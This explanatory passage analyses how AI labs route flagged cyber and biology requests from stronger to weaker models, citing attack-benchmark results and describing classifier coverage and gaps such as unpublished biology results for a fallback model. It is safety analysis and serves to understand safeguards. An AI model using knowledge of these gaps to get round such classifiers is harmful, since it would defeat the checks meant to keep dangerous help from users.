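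A model can also be weaker overall without being weaker at a particular task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of its simulated network attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 53%. But when the security company Irregular tested the models on finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 75%. Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software, so the small difference may mean nothing. Still, on these results, rerouting requests from the newer model to the older one would reduce help with a long operation much more than help with a single flaw.

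The weaker model needs safeguards too. Anthropic points out that its Opus models have strong safeguards of their own, which may block a request even after the first classifier has rerouted it to them. In biology, Opus 5 has protections similar to those of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so they also cover context that passes between models. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request can trigger the checks again if it is still in the conversation. OpenAI did not make clear whether GPT-5's biology checks covered whole conversations.

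In the API, a flagged request stops and returns a code that gives the reason, unless the developer has set up fallback to the weaker model. The safety of the arrangement therefore doesn't depend on a router being present.

OpenAI published no biology results for gpt-5-main, so it could not have publicly justified using that model as a fallback for gpt-5-thinking on biology questions. The ordinary router could still leave biology questions with gpt-5-main.
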